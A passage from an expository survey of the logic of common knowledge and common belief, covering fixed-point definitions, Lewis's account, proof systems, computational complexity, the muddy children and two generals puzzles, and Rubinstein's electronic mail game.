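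By the fixed-point definition, p is not common belief at any world. If it were, there would be an earliest world where it was. Everyone there would believe that p is common belief, although this is not true at any earlier world.

One could try to repair the iteration by adding a level at which everyone believes that all the finite levels hold, then another above that, and so on through the infinite ordinal numbers. In any given model, this eventually yields the fixed-point notion, but Lismont and Mongin prove that no single stopping point works for all models. Heifetz, in *Iterative and fixed point common belief* (1999), proves corresponding results for logics with infinitely long conjunctions. In the basic system of epistemic logic, common belief is provably equivalent to all the finite levels together. If we assume only monotonicity, common belief implies every level, including the infinite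 ones, but no level implies common belief.

The agents in this example can't combine even two beliefs. At world 2 they believe that they are at world 0 and also believe that they are at world 1. But the gap also arises for agents who can combine any finite number of things they know, and whose knowledge satisfies S4, as van Benthem and Sarenac show in *The Geometry of Knowledge*.

In their models, worlds are points in a space, and regions of the space represent pieces of evidence an agent could have. She knows p at a point if p is true throughout some region around it. Suppose a quantity is exactly 0 and she can measure it as finely as she likes, but never perfectly. For every number n, she can know that it is within 1/n of 0. Any two such measurements combine into one, because two intervals around 0 overlap in another interval around 0. But infinitely many intervals may have only the point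 0 in common, and no measurement establishes that the quantity is exactly 0. So she knows each of infinitely many things but not all of them together.

Van Benthem and Sarenac use this to show that the two definitions can differ. Their worlds are the points with rational coordinates in a plane, where a's evidence consists of short horizontal intervals and b's of short vertical ones. A row of ever smaller squares along the horizontal axis converges to the origin. At every point on the axis inside the nth square, n levels of mutual knowledge of p hold, but at some of these points the next level fails.

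For any particular level, a has an interval around the origin short enough to avoid all the squares where that level fails, so every level holds at the origin. But each of her intervals includes part of the axis where some level or other fails, so she doesn't know that every level holds. The fixed-point definition requires her to know this, so at the origin p is not common knowledge in that sense. The construction is artificial, and van Benthem and Sarenac leave open whether the rational plane has any deeper meaning as a model of information. The measuring example is more natural, and is enough to cast doubt on the assumption about infinitely many things for knowledge that comes from evidence.

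### Lewis and the public event

Neither definition explains how people come to have common knowledge, and they can hardly work through the levels one at a time. Yet if a goat walks into the room, in an example of Stalnaker's, it is at once common knowledge that there is a goat in the room. Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) starts from events like this. According to his definition, which Vromen (2023) examines in *Reasoning with reasons*, p is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds such that:

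- everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone in the group that everyone in it has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone in the group that p.

Here A "indicates" p to someone if having reason to believe that A holds would thereby give her reason to believe p. In the example, A is the goat walking in, in full view of everyone, and p is "there is a goat in the room". Lewis also assumed that the members have reason to believe that their background information and standards of reasoning are similar enough for A to indicate the same things to all of them.

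He claimed that these conditions generate an endless series: everyone has reason to believe p, everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe p, and so on. But Vromen points out that Lewis gave no formal proof of the step from each level to the next. Cubitt and Sugden filled the gap in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). For them, a has reason to believe p if p follows by the rules of reasoning that a accepts. With R_a p for "a has reason to believe p", their proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives it, begins like this:

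1. R_a(A holds), by Lewis's definition.
2. A indicates to a that R_b(A holds), by the definition.
3. A indicates to a that p, by the definition.
4. R_a p, from lines 1 and 3.
5. R_a(A indicates to b that p), from line 3 and the shared standards.
6. A indicates to a that R_b p, from lines 2 and 5.
7. R_a R_b p, from lines 1 and 6.

The step to line 6 uses a new axiom. If A indicates to a that b has reason to believe that A holds, and a has reason to believe that A indicates p to b, then A indicates to a that b has reason to believe p. Since a and b can be any two members of the group, line 6 can replace line 3 in another round, with R_b p instead of p. That round yields claims with three operators, the next one claims with four, and so on.

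Vromen objects that people can have reasons to believe contradictory things. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to believe that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to believe that he wasn't. Cubitt and Sugden don't allow for this, because they assume that each person's rules of reasoning are consistent. Their account also gives everyone reason to believe every tautology. In 2005, Giacomo Sillari had tried to state Lewis's theory with possible worlds instead, but Vromen uses a model with two worlds to show that two of Sillari's principles contradict each other.

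Vromen's own version treats reasons as objects that can be combined. If r is agent a's reason to believe that A holds, and s is her reason to believe that A implies p, then r and s together form a reason to believe p. The endless series then requires a counterpart of the distribution axiom, but not necessitation. Agents need reasons to believe only two elementary logical principles, one of which is that a conjunction follows from its two halves. However, combining reasons seems to create a new difficulty, because someone with a reason to believe that Nixon was a pacifist and a reason to believe that he wasn't can combine them into a reason to believe a contradiction.

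Lewis's conditions don't guarantee that p is true, since the evidence for p can be misleading. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate for this reason.

### What each account asks of finite minds

Barwise, in *Three views of common knowledge*, compared the endless iteration, the fixed point and a "shared environment" view, which appeals to a situation that the participants share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fixed-point view goes back to an informal proposal by Gilbert Harman, which Barwise made precise. Suppose a waiter spills gravy on a guest's dress and says, "It was my fault." The waiter and the guest are then in a situation where both have heard the apology and both know they are in that situation. Harman treated this circularity as fundamental and defined common knowledge in terms of it.

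Barwise argued that no two of the three views are equivalent. He thought that the fixed point best captures what people ordinarily mean by common knowledge, and that the shared environment helps to explain how they use it. But whether these two views differ depends on how one models the shared environment. Van Benthem and Sarenac prove that if it is modelled as evidence that a and b both have, it gives exactly the fixed-point notion. In their model, p is common knowledge at a point when some region that counts as evidence for both a and b guarantees p.

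A familiar complaint about common knowledge is that nobody can hold an endless series of thoughts about other people's thoughts in mind. People can have infinitely many beliefs when one simple thought covers them all. For example, most people believe, of every number above a million, that it is above ten. But a claim with twenty nested operators is hard even to understand.

The endless iteration requires infinitely many beliefs if "knows" means that the person actually has the thought, but not if K_a describes only what a's information settles, as in the example of the die. In a related distinction, Barwise holds that the assumptions that make the iteration equivalent to the fixed point are false for knowledge, but not so implausible for merely *having information*, at least in finite situations.

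Under the fixed-point definition, each person may need to believe only that p and that p is common knowledge. The endless series of beliefs about beliefs follows only if people also believe everything that these two beliefs imply. All the models above, including the neighbourhood models, assume that they do. Someone whose explicit beliefs aren't closed under deduction could satisfy the fixed-point condition without ever thinking about the fifth level of the series.

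Lewis's account is the least demanding, because people can have a reason to believe something without believing it. He described the series as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", and expected people to form actual beliefs only at the first few levels. Cubitt and Sugden worked out that, for people to have actual beliefs at every level, everyone would have to believe everything they have reason to believe, and the public event would also have to indicate to everyone that they all reason this well. They accept that this is unrealistic and not what Lewis intended.

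Margaret Gilbert's 1989 account gives each person at the table an imagined "smooth-reasoner" counterpart with no limits on time, memory or reasoning ability. If the people can all perceive the goat, and can perceive that the others perceive it, their counterparts work through every level of the endless reasoning. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the people themselves know all this only if they know whatever their counterparts work out, and Gilbert does not explicitly say that they do.

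## Proof systems for common knowledge

One can check whether p is common knowledge in a given model by following the agents' links. A proof doesn't use a model, so a proof system must capture the infinitely many levels of common knowledge with sentences of finite length.

No formula built from the individual knowledge operators is equivalent to C_G p. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this with two rows of worlds like the one in the previous section. In one row p is false only at the far end, and in the other p is true everywhere. A formula with at most d nested operators, evaluated at w0, depends only on worlds within d steps of w0. If both rows are longer than that, the formula has the same truth value at w0 in each, but p is common knowledge only in the second row. C_G therefore needs principles of its own, and it is enough to add two to a normal logic of knowledge:

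- the *fixed-point axiom*, C_G φ → E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ);
- the *induction rule*: from φ → E_G(ψ ∧ φ), infer φ → C_G ψ.

The axiom yields the levels of mutual knowledge one at a time. Here is the second level, that everyone knows that everyone knows p:

1. C_G p → E_G(p ∧ C_G p), the fixed-point axiom.
2. C_G p → E_G p, from line 1, since whoever knows a conjunction knows its first half.
3. C_G p → E_G C_G p, from line 1, using the second half.
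4. E_G C_G p → E_G E_G p, from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
5. C_G p → E_G E_G p, from lines 3 and 4.

Applying the last two steps to line 5 instead of line 2 gives the third level, and so on.

We can use the axiom to derive what follows from common knowledge, but not to prove that anything is common knowledge, because the axiom would hold even if C_G φ were always false. The induction rule lets us prove that something is common knowledge. Suppose that its premise is valid and that φ is true at w. Then everyone at w knows both ψ and φ, so both are true at every world one step away. Since φ is true at those worlds, the same argument applies there, and repeating it shows that ψ is true at every reachable world.

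The rule also gives common knowledge positive introspection. By line 3, C_G p implies that everyone knows C_G p. Substituting C_G p for both φ and ψ in the rule yields C_G p → C_G C_G p. This proof doesn't use axiom 4 for individuals, so the result holds even for a group of people like Mr Magoo, who may know things without knowing that they know them.

### A public fact

Let g be "a goat has walked into the room" and p "there is an animal in the room". Suppose that nobody in the room can miss a goat:

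1. g → E_G g, an assumption: if a goat walks in, everyone knows it.
2. g → p, since goats are animals.
3. E_G g → E_G(p ∧ g), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. g → E_G(p ∧ g), from lines 1 and 3.
5. g → C_G p, by the induction rule.

The proof is short because line 1 is a strong assumption. Like necessitation, the induction rule applies only to theorems, so lines 1 and 2 have to be axioms about the situation, true at every world. Everyone then knows that a goat can't go unnoticed, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. If line 1 were true at some worlds but not all, the conclusion might not follow. At w0 in the five-world row, p is true and everyone knows it, so p → E_G p is true there, but p is not common knowledge.

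Another version of the principle, the *induction axiom*, makes this assumption explicit:

C_G(φ → E_G φ) → (φ → C_G φ).

Under the induction axiom, if it is common knowledge that everyone knows φ whenever φ is true, then φ is common knowledge whenever it is true. Herzig and Perrotin, in *On the axiomatisation of common knowledge*, derive the induction rule and this axiom from each other, assuming T. In Lewis's account, a public event "indicates" something to everyone, and some explanations of the rule use the same idea, with φ indicating ψ. Because the axiom gives the same results with φ alone, Herzig and Perrotin conclude that Kripke models don't represent indication at all. In the example, people infer the animal from the goat by ordinary deduction, which every agent in a Kripke model does perfectly.

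### Why the logic is not compact

Consider the infinite set of sentences

¬C_G p, E_G p, E_G^2 p, E_G^3 p, …

They can't all be true at one world of a Kripke model, because C_G p is true wherever every level holds. But any finite number of them can be true together. If the highest level among them is the third, they are all true at w0 in the five-world row, where the first three levels hold and the fourth fails. A longer row works for higher levels. A logic is *compact* if a set of sentences can be true together whenever each finite part of it can. So logics with common knowledge are not compact.

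C_G p is true at every world where E_G p, E_G^2 p, E_G^3 p and so on are all true, but no sound proof system can derive it from these premises. A derivation is a finite list, so it can use only finitely many of them, and C_G p is false at some world where those are true.

A system is *strongly complete* if it can derive from any set of premises, finite or infinite, everything that follows from them. No sound system with finite proofs can be strongly complete for common knowledge. Such a system can still be *weakly complete*, meaning that every valid sentence is a theorem. Weak completeness also covers arguments with finitely many premises, since one can join the premises with "and" and prove that the conjunction implies the conclusion.

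Liang and Wáng (2023) meet the same limit in *Epistemic Logic over Similarity Graphs*. They prove strong completeness for their languages without common knowledge, but only weak completeness for those with it. In their models, an agent can't tell two states apart if they are alike in every respect she can judge.

### Completeness for one sentence at a time

The completeness proof for the basic system used maximal consistent sets of sentences as worlds. This construction fails when the language includes common knowledge. The infinite set above counts as consistent because no finite part of it is refutable, so some maximal consistent set contains all of it. In the resulting model, every level of mutual knowledge of p holds at that world, so C_G p is true there even though the set contains ¬C_G p.

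The solution is to build a separate finite model for each sentence φ that has no derivation. Only finitely many sentences matter to the truth of φ, mainly its own parts and their negations. The worlds are now maximal consistent sets of sentences from this finite list, which cannot contain infinitely many levels.

The hardest step is to show that a world contains C_G ψ if ψ is true at every world reachable from it. This is where the proof needs the induction rule:

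1. Let W be the set of worlds from which one can reach only worlds where ψ is true. Every link from a world in W leads to a world where ψ is true, and that world is also in W.
2. Each world is a finite set of sentences, so their conjunction describes it. Since W is finite too, one can join the descriptions of its members with "or" into a single sentence χ.
3. Line 1 makes it possible to prove χ → E_G(ψ ∧ χ).
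4. By the induction rule, χ → C_G ψ is a theorem.
5. The description of each world in W therefore implies C_G ψ, so each of these worlds contains C_G ψ.

If W were infinite, χ would not be a sentence. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 proof by Dexter Kozen and Rohit Parikh for a logic of computer programs. Halpern and Moses gave the first such proofs for several agents in 1992. The result holds for the basic system, S4, S5 and KD45, among others.

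Since the finite model's size has a known limit, a computer can in principle decide whether any sentence about common knowledge is valid. Lismont and Mongin (1994) point out in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge* that this is unexpected. Refuting claims about an operator at least as strong as an infinite conjunction might seem to require infinite models.

### What common knowledge costs in computation

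A sentence is *satisfiable* if it is true at some world of some model, and φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the difficulty of testing satisfiability, from results by Halpern and Moses:

| Logic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| S5, one agent | NP-complete |
| S5, two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| S5, two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

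A problem is in NP if a computer can check a correct guess in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sentence's length. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using polynomial memory, however long that takes, and in EXPTIME if a computer can solve it in time that grows exponentially. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

Satisfiability for a single S5 agent is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic, so whether it has a polynomial-time method depends on the open question of whether P equals NP. With one agent, one can rewrite every sentence without nested knowledge operators, but this is no longer possible with two. Adding common knowledge then makes satisfiability one of the hardest problems in EXPTIME, and no polynomial-time method can solve those.

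These are worst cases, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues expect useful programs despite them. Evaluating a sentence in a given finite model is also much easier, taking time polynomial in the sizes of the sentence and the model. But the model may be huge, since n atomic sentences can require 2^n worlds even for one agent.

More agents do not necessarily make the problem harder. *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents* (Halpern and Shore, 2018) considers groups with no fixed limit on their size, such as the nodes of the internet. "Everyone knows p" can then no longer be written as a finite conjunction. The axioms can express that if everyone knows p, then each particular agent does, but they cannot express the converse. The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule, with some extra axioms for E_G, still yield every valid sentence.

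Testing satisfiability still takes roughly exponential time, provided the algorithm can determine how groups overlap. The overlap matters because, for example, "everyone in G knows p, but not everyone in H does" is satisfiable only if H has a member outside G.

### Proofs a computer can search for

Jäger explains in *Modal Fixed Point Logics* that axiom systems like these are a poor basis for automated proof, mainly because of modus ponens. To prove ψ by this rule, one must find some φ such that both φ and φ → ψ are provable, and φ could be any sentence. The induction rule can require a similar guess. In the goat example, g itself was the right choice for φ, but the completeness proof needed the long sentence χ.

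Jäger works in a more general logic, the modal μ-calculus, which has an operator for the greatest fixed point of any suitable condition. The two principles for C_G are instances of the μ-calculus's general principles. Computer scientists use greatest fixed points to state safety properties, for example that p stays true at every step of every run of a program. Common knowledge has the same form, because it requires p to be true along every chain of links.

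One way to avoid guessing is to infer θ → C_G p from the infinitely many premises θ → E_G p, θ → E_G^2 p, θ → E_G^3 p and so on. With this rule, one can derive C_G p from all the levels together, which no finite proof can do. But a proof that uses this rule is infinite, so nobody can write it out in full. Jäger's notes therefore cover finite deductive systems as well as infinitary ones.

Zenger (2026), in *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*, uses *cyclic* proofs, which are finite but may return to an earlier line. Here, common knowledge of p also requires p to be true. To prove g → C_G p in the goat example, one must show that g implies p and that g implies that each person knows C_G p. The first part is easy. For the second, each person knows g if g is true, so it is enough to show that g implies C_G p. That was the original goal, so the proof can stop there. The circularity is harmless because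 each pass around the loop accounts for one more level of knowledge. The goal determines a finite set of sentences that can appear in such a proof, so a computer can search for proofs, and Zenger shows that exponential time is enough.

Zenger's logic, which Jäger and Michel Marti introduced, is also *intuitionistic*. It does not assume that every sentence is either true or false, and its worlds are stages at which information grows. In a community of mathematicians, for example, each world contains the theorems proved so far, and no single mathematician has heard of them all. Any world that an agent considers possible at a later stage must already be possible for her at the earlier stage, so that nobody loses knowledge merely because someone else has proved a theorem. The fixed-point axiom and a version of the induction rule still hold, so neither depends on classical logic.

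However, S5 is a poor fit for these mathematicians. At any later stage, an S5 agent considers that stage possible, so she must have considered it possible from the start. Since accessibility in S5 is symmetric, she also considers the first stage possible at every later one. She therefore knows only what was established at the first stage, so she either knows a given p at the start or never will. Zenger describes such agents as "hyper-skeptical" because they distrust every theorem proved later.

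### Knowing whether

Herzig and Perrotin find the meaning of the induction axiom hard to grasp, and propose another axiom instead:

C_G(E_G φ ∨ E_G ¬φ) → (C_G φ ∨ C_G ¬φ).

If it is common knowledge that everyone knows whether φ, then it is common knowledge whether φ. Suppose that a coin lies on a table between two people, and it is common knowledge that both can see which side is up. Then it is common knowledge which side is up. The new axiom follows from the induction axiom and T:

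1. Assume C_G(E_G φ ∨ E_G ¬φ).
2. By T, nobody can know ¬φ if φ is true, so in that case everyone knows φ. This gives C_G(φ → E_G φ).
3. By the induction axiom, φ → C_G φ.
4. The same argument for ¬φ gives ¬φ → C_G ¬φ.
5. Since φ is either true or false, C_G φ ∨ C_G ¬φ.

Herzig and Perrotin also derive the induction axiom from the new one, assuming S5 for individual knowledge. The induction axiom requires only that everyone notices when φ is true, while the new axiom also requires that everyone notices when φ is false. In S5 the second condition follows from the first. Because links run both ways, if φ is false, everyone knows that not everyone knows φ. They also know that everyone would have noticed if φ were true, so they can conclude that it is false.

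This step fails in S4. In Stalnaker's treatment of the worlds h and r, Zoe knows that there is a hen when a real hen is clucking, but when she hears only a recording, she doesn't know that there is no hen. Herzig and Perrotin suspect that their axiom is too weak to replace induction if T is the only assumption about individual knowledge added to the basic system, but they have no proof.

### Common belief and a bad telephone line

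Without T, the new axiom fails, as Herzig and Perrotin show with a misunderstanding between two people. Here is a version of it. A friend telephones a and b together to say that dinner is on Sunday (p). The line is bad, so a hears that dinner is on and b hears that it is off. Each takes it for granted that they both heard the same thing. The model has three worlds:

- w, the actual world, where dinner is on and the misunderstanding has occurred;
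- u, where dinner is on and both heard so;
- v, where dinner is off and both heard so.

Agent a's belief relation leads from w only to u, and agent b's leads from w only to v. Both relations lead from u only to u and from v only to v. Both are serial, transitive and Euclidean, so a and b are KD45 agents.

| Sentence | w | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| a believes p | true | true | false |
| b believes p | false | true | false |
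| p is common belief | false | true | false |
| It is common belief that p is not common belief | false | false | true |

The worlds reachable from w are u, where both believe p, and v, where both believe ¬p. So at w it is common belief that either everyone believes p or everyone believes ¬p. But neither p nor ¬p is common belief there, so the axiom is false at w.

The last two rows show that common belief also lacks negative introspection. At w, p is not common belief. This fact could be common belief at w only if it held at both u and v, but p is common belief at u. Each agent has perfect access to her own beliefs, but whether p is common belief also depends on the other agent's beliefs, and a is wrong about b's.

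Common knowledge among S5 agents retains negative introspection. If a world where p is false is reachable from w, it is also reachable from every world reachable from w, because the links run in both directions. Positive introspection holds for both common knowledge and common belief, since its proof needs only the fixed-point axiom and the induction rule.

### How little the individuals need

All the systems so far have assumed a normal logic for each agent. Lismont and Mongin show that common belief requires much less. For individual belief, their weakest system assumes only monotonicity, which means that agents believe whatever any one of their beliefs entails. They may believe two things without believing their conjunction, and they may believe nothing at all. For common belief, the system adds the fixed-point axiom, monotonicity, and a version of the induction rule that infers E_G φ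 → C_G φ from φ → E_G φ, where E_G and C_G now stand for belief.

This system is sound and complete for monotonic neighbourhood models if common belief is defined as a fixed point, but it is unsound if common belief is defined by endless iteration. At the world ω from the previous section, every finite level of mutual belief in p holds, so p would be common belief there on the iterative definition. By the fixed-point axiom, everyone at ω would then believe that p is common belief, but they don't believe this. The finite axioms therefore describe the iterative definition only where it coincides with the fixed-point definition, as it does in Kripke models.

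Monotonicity is hard to do without. Without it, someone might believe "p, and p is common belief" without believing p, so the fixed-point axiom would no longer guarantee that everyone believes p when p is common belief. Lismont and Mongin considered agents whose beliefs are closed only under logical equivalence, but met technical problems with common belief.

The author in the preface paradox could be a monotonic agent, since such an agent need not believe the conjunction of her claims. But monotonic agents are still far from ordinary people. A monotonic student who believes the conjunction of the axioms of geometry must also believe Pythagoras's theorem.

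## Whether finite agents can reach common knowledge

The proof about the goat relies on the assumption that nobody could fail to notice the goat. But messages can go missing or arrive late, and the same object can look slightly different to two people. Several arguments for the claim that common knowledge is rare or even impossible start from ordinary facts like these.

### The cook's announcement

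Three diners have sauce on their faces from eating spareribs. Each can see the other two faces but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly so that anyone who knows she is messy can wipe her face. Nobody moves at the first or second ring. At the third, all three reach for a napkin. This version of the story appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but most authors call it the muddy children puzzle and have a father speaking to children with mud on their foreheads.

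A model of the puzzle has eight worlds, one for each combination of clean and messy faces. A diner can't tell apart two worlds that differ only in her own face. The announcement and the two silences then rule out worlds:

| What happens | Worlds it rules out | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| The cook's announcement | the one where nobody is messy | 7 |
| Nobody moves at the first ring | the three where exactly one diner is messy | 4 |
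| Nobody moves at the second ring | the three where exactly two are messy | 1 |

If only one diner were messy, she would see two clean faces and, having heard the cook, would know at the first ring that the sauce was on her own. If two were messy, each would see one messy face. When the other didn't move at the first ring, each would realise that she was messy too, and would wipe her face at the second. Since nobody moves at either ring, all three must be messy.

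The puzzle is that the cook told the diners something they already knew. Let m be "at least one diner is messy". Each diner sees two messy faces, so everyone knows m. Everyone also knows that everyone knows m, since a, for example, can see that b is looking at c's messy face. But they don't all know that everyone knows that everyone knows m. Diner a can't rule out that her own face is clean. If it were, b couldn't rule out that a and b were both clean, and if they both were, c couldn't rule out that nobody was messy. So K_a K_b K_c m is false.

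Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that with k messy faces, mutual knowledge of m holds up to level k − 1, but the messy diners need level k to work out their own condition. The announcement supplies level k and every higher level. If the cook had whispered the same words to each diner without the others noticing, nobody would have learned anything. Without any announcement, the messy diners would never work out their condition, however often the bell rang. A diner who saw only clean faces would have no reason to think that she was messy, so silence at the first ring would rule out nothing.

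### Two generals

Three messy diners need only three levels of knowledge, but some tasks require every level. The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced one such task in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan to attack yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

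Suppose general A sends general B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. If B sends a confirmation and it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A knows this. Each delivered message adds one level of nested knowledge, and neither general is willing to attack if his last message may not have arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose the generals have a plan that guarantees that they attack together or not at all, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the plan has them attack:

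1. The number isn't zero, because the generals don't attack without communicating.
2. The sender of the last delivered message can't tell whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it hadn't.
3. The other general would then attack too, since the plan never lets one attack alone.
4. So they would attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

A similar argument shows that when messages between S5 agents may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without any messages. If some member of a group of such agents can't tell two worlds apart, a sentence is common knowledge at both or at neither, because each world is reachable from the other. If we remove the delivered messages one at a time, starting with the last, the sender can't tell the difference at each step, so what is common knowledge stays the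 same. Some facts can still become common knowledge without messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

The proof is about plans that *guarantee* a joint attack. Halpern and Moses point out that the generals can use a plan where, if one attacks, the other very probably does too. For instance, if each messenger independently has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, A can send ten and attack regardless, with a one in ten billion chance that none arrives.

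### Uncertain timing

Agents may be unable to reach common knowledge even if every message arrives. Halpern and Moses imagine two computers, R2 and D2. It is common knowledge that a message from R2 to D2 takes either no time or exactly one second. Suppose that at noon R2 sends D2 a message that doesn't include the time.

R2 can't be sure that D2 has the message until one second past noon. D2 can't tell whether the message took a second to arrive, so it must wait one second after receiving it before it knows that R2 knows that D2 has it. R2 can't rule out that D2 received it at one second past noon, so R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has it only at two seconds past noon. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so the levels never all hold at once.

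If every message took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge one second past noon that R2 had sent this one. The same would be true if the two computers shared a clock and the message stated when R2 sent it. In both cases R2 and D2 can gain common knowledge at the same instant. This is necessary because, by the fixed-point axiom, whenever something is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is. Everyone's information must therefore change at once when it becomes common knowledge.

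Halpern and Moses argue that no practical system can guarantee this, because there is always some slight uncertainty about when a message arrives or when a processor starts running. Strictly speaking, then, nothing new ever becomes common knowledge in such systems. The same goes for people. The diners don't all take in the cook's words at exactly the same instant, so even they don't gain common knowledge that someone is messy. (They can still clean their faces, since three levels are enough for that.)

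One response is to weaken the concept. Let E^ε p mean that everyone comes to know p at some point within an interval of length ε around the present. *ε-common knowledge* of p is then the greatest solution of X = E^ε(p ∧ X). A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of each other produces it, and agents need it for actions that must happen within ε of each other. But it doesn't behave much like knowledge. If p changes from true to false during the interval, everyone may come to know p and later ¬p within it, so E^ε p and E^ε ¬p can both be true.

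Another response is for R2 and D2 to act as if the message were common knowledge, R2 as soon as it sends the message and D2 as soon as it receives it. R2 is then wrong for at most a second. Databases that keep copies in several places have a similar problem, because the copies may disagree for a short time after a transaction.

Other mistakes of this kind, like the misunderstanding on the bad telephone line, last longer. Guarino and Ziegler (2025) show in *Capturing Misalignment* that people with such mistaken beliefs about each other may make speculative trades, even under assumptions that normally rule such trades out.

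### Common knowledge without a common moment

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, change the definition so that people no longer have to gain common knowledge at the same instant. They assign each person an event that she notices when it happens, such as sending or receiving a message. A fact is common knowledge relative to these events if each person, at her own event, knows the fact, knows that the others know it at theirs, knows that the others know this too at theirs, and so on without end.

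Suppose a pigeon carrying a note between two cities always arrives in seven to eight hours. The contents of the note are common knowledge between the sender when she releases the pigeon and the receiver when it lands. There is no single time at which they become common knowledge, because the sender and receiver take part at different times.

A person's event can also be her own watch reaching a certain time, in which case the common knowledge is relative to a time stamp. Suppose that a sends her message at ten o'clock by her watch or not at all, that it takes at most two hours to arrive, and that the two watches never differ by more than ten minutes. If she sends the message, the fact that she sent it is common knowledge relative to one o'clock on each person's own watch, although neither knows exactly when the other's watch shows one.

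Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message makes its contents common knowledge in this sense exactly when delivery is guaranteed, so that in every possible history the message is either both sent and received or neither. They apply the result to generals whose messenger always arrives, but takes between one and two hours. The attack is at sundown, each general needs an hour to prepare, and neither has an accurate clock. The first general can start preparing on sending the messenger at about noon, and the second when the messenger arrives. On the traditional definition, they don't gain common knowledge in time. In a family of such games where a failed attack is infinitely bad, the generals have an equilibrium with a successful attack exactly when they can gain the new kind of common knowledge in time.

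This convincingly answers the problem of timing, because the generals' success never depended on learning anything at the same moment. It doesn't help Gray's generals, whose messages may be lost. Gonczarowski and Moses don't see this as a defect. They argue that the benefits of common knowledge also disappear when delivery is unreliable, so a concept that still applied there shouldn't be called common knowledge.

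### The electronic mail game

One might expect the benefits to return gradually as messages become more reliable. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave a famous example in which they don't. Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. They are playing one of two games, and here is a version with small numbers as payoffs:

| Own choice | Other player's choice | Payoff in game a | Payoff in game b |
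|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 0 |
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | −4 | −4 |
| B | B | 0 | 2 |

In game a, A is better whatever the other player does. In game b, the players do best if both choose B, but B is risky because a player who chooses it loses 4 if the other chooses A. If q is the probability that the other player chooses B, then B yields 2q − 4(1 − q) on average and A yields q, so B is better only if q is above 80 per cent.

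In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, game a has a probability of 51 per cent and game b 49 per cent. Of the two players, Lizzi and Joanna, only Lizzi learns which game it is. If it is game b, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, which replies with a confirmation. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Suppose each message has a 1 per cent chance of failing. When the messages stop, each player sees how many her own computer has sent.

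1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows it is game a and chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has received nothing, game a is about 99 per cent likely, so she chooses A.
3. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. The chance of the message failing was 1 per cent, and the chance of it arriving and the confirmation failing was 0.99 per cent. So it is slightly more likely than not that Joanna received nothing and will choose A. The chance that she will choose B is below 50 per cent, which isn't enough, so Lizzi chooses A.
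4. Suppose Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more. For the same reason, the confirmation probably failed. If so, Lizzi is in the position described in step 3 and will choose A, so Joanna chooses A too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. After twenty deliveries, both players know that it is game b, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. They still choose A and get nothing, when they could have had 2 each. Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical. According to *Faulty Communication*, the conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

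However, the confirmations cause this problem. Suppose Lizzi's computer can send only one message and Joanna's can't reply. In game b, Lizzi is then 99 per cent sure that the message has arrived. She can safely choose B if Joanna chooses B on receiving it, and Joanna has good reason to do so. They then coordinate on B in 99 out of 100 plays of game b, although Lizzi never knows that Joanna knows which game it is. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion about another variant, in which players can choose the risky action if messages fail rarely enough, given the payoffs. The way players communicate therefore matters more than the number of levels of knowledge they reach.

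### Common p-belief

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced the concept of common p-belief, which explains the difference between the two versions of the game. Here p is a number rather than a sentence. A person *p-believes* something if she gives it a probability of at least p. Something is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

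In the version with one message, whenever the message arrives, Joanna is certain that it has and Lizzi gives this a probability of 99 per cent. Each therefore gives at least 99 per cent to the claim that both give at least 99 per cent to its arrival, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. Both are also certain of game b, so it is common 0.99-belief that they are playing it. This exceeds the 80 per cent confidence in the other player that B requires.

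If every message that arrives triggers a confirmation, with no limit on the number of rounds, the players don't even reach common 0.5-belief. A player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that her last message was lost than that the reply was. Each further level of 0.5-belief therefore requires another delivered message, just as each further level of knowledge does, and only finitely many messages arrive.

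### The height of a mast

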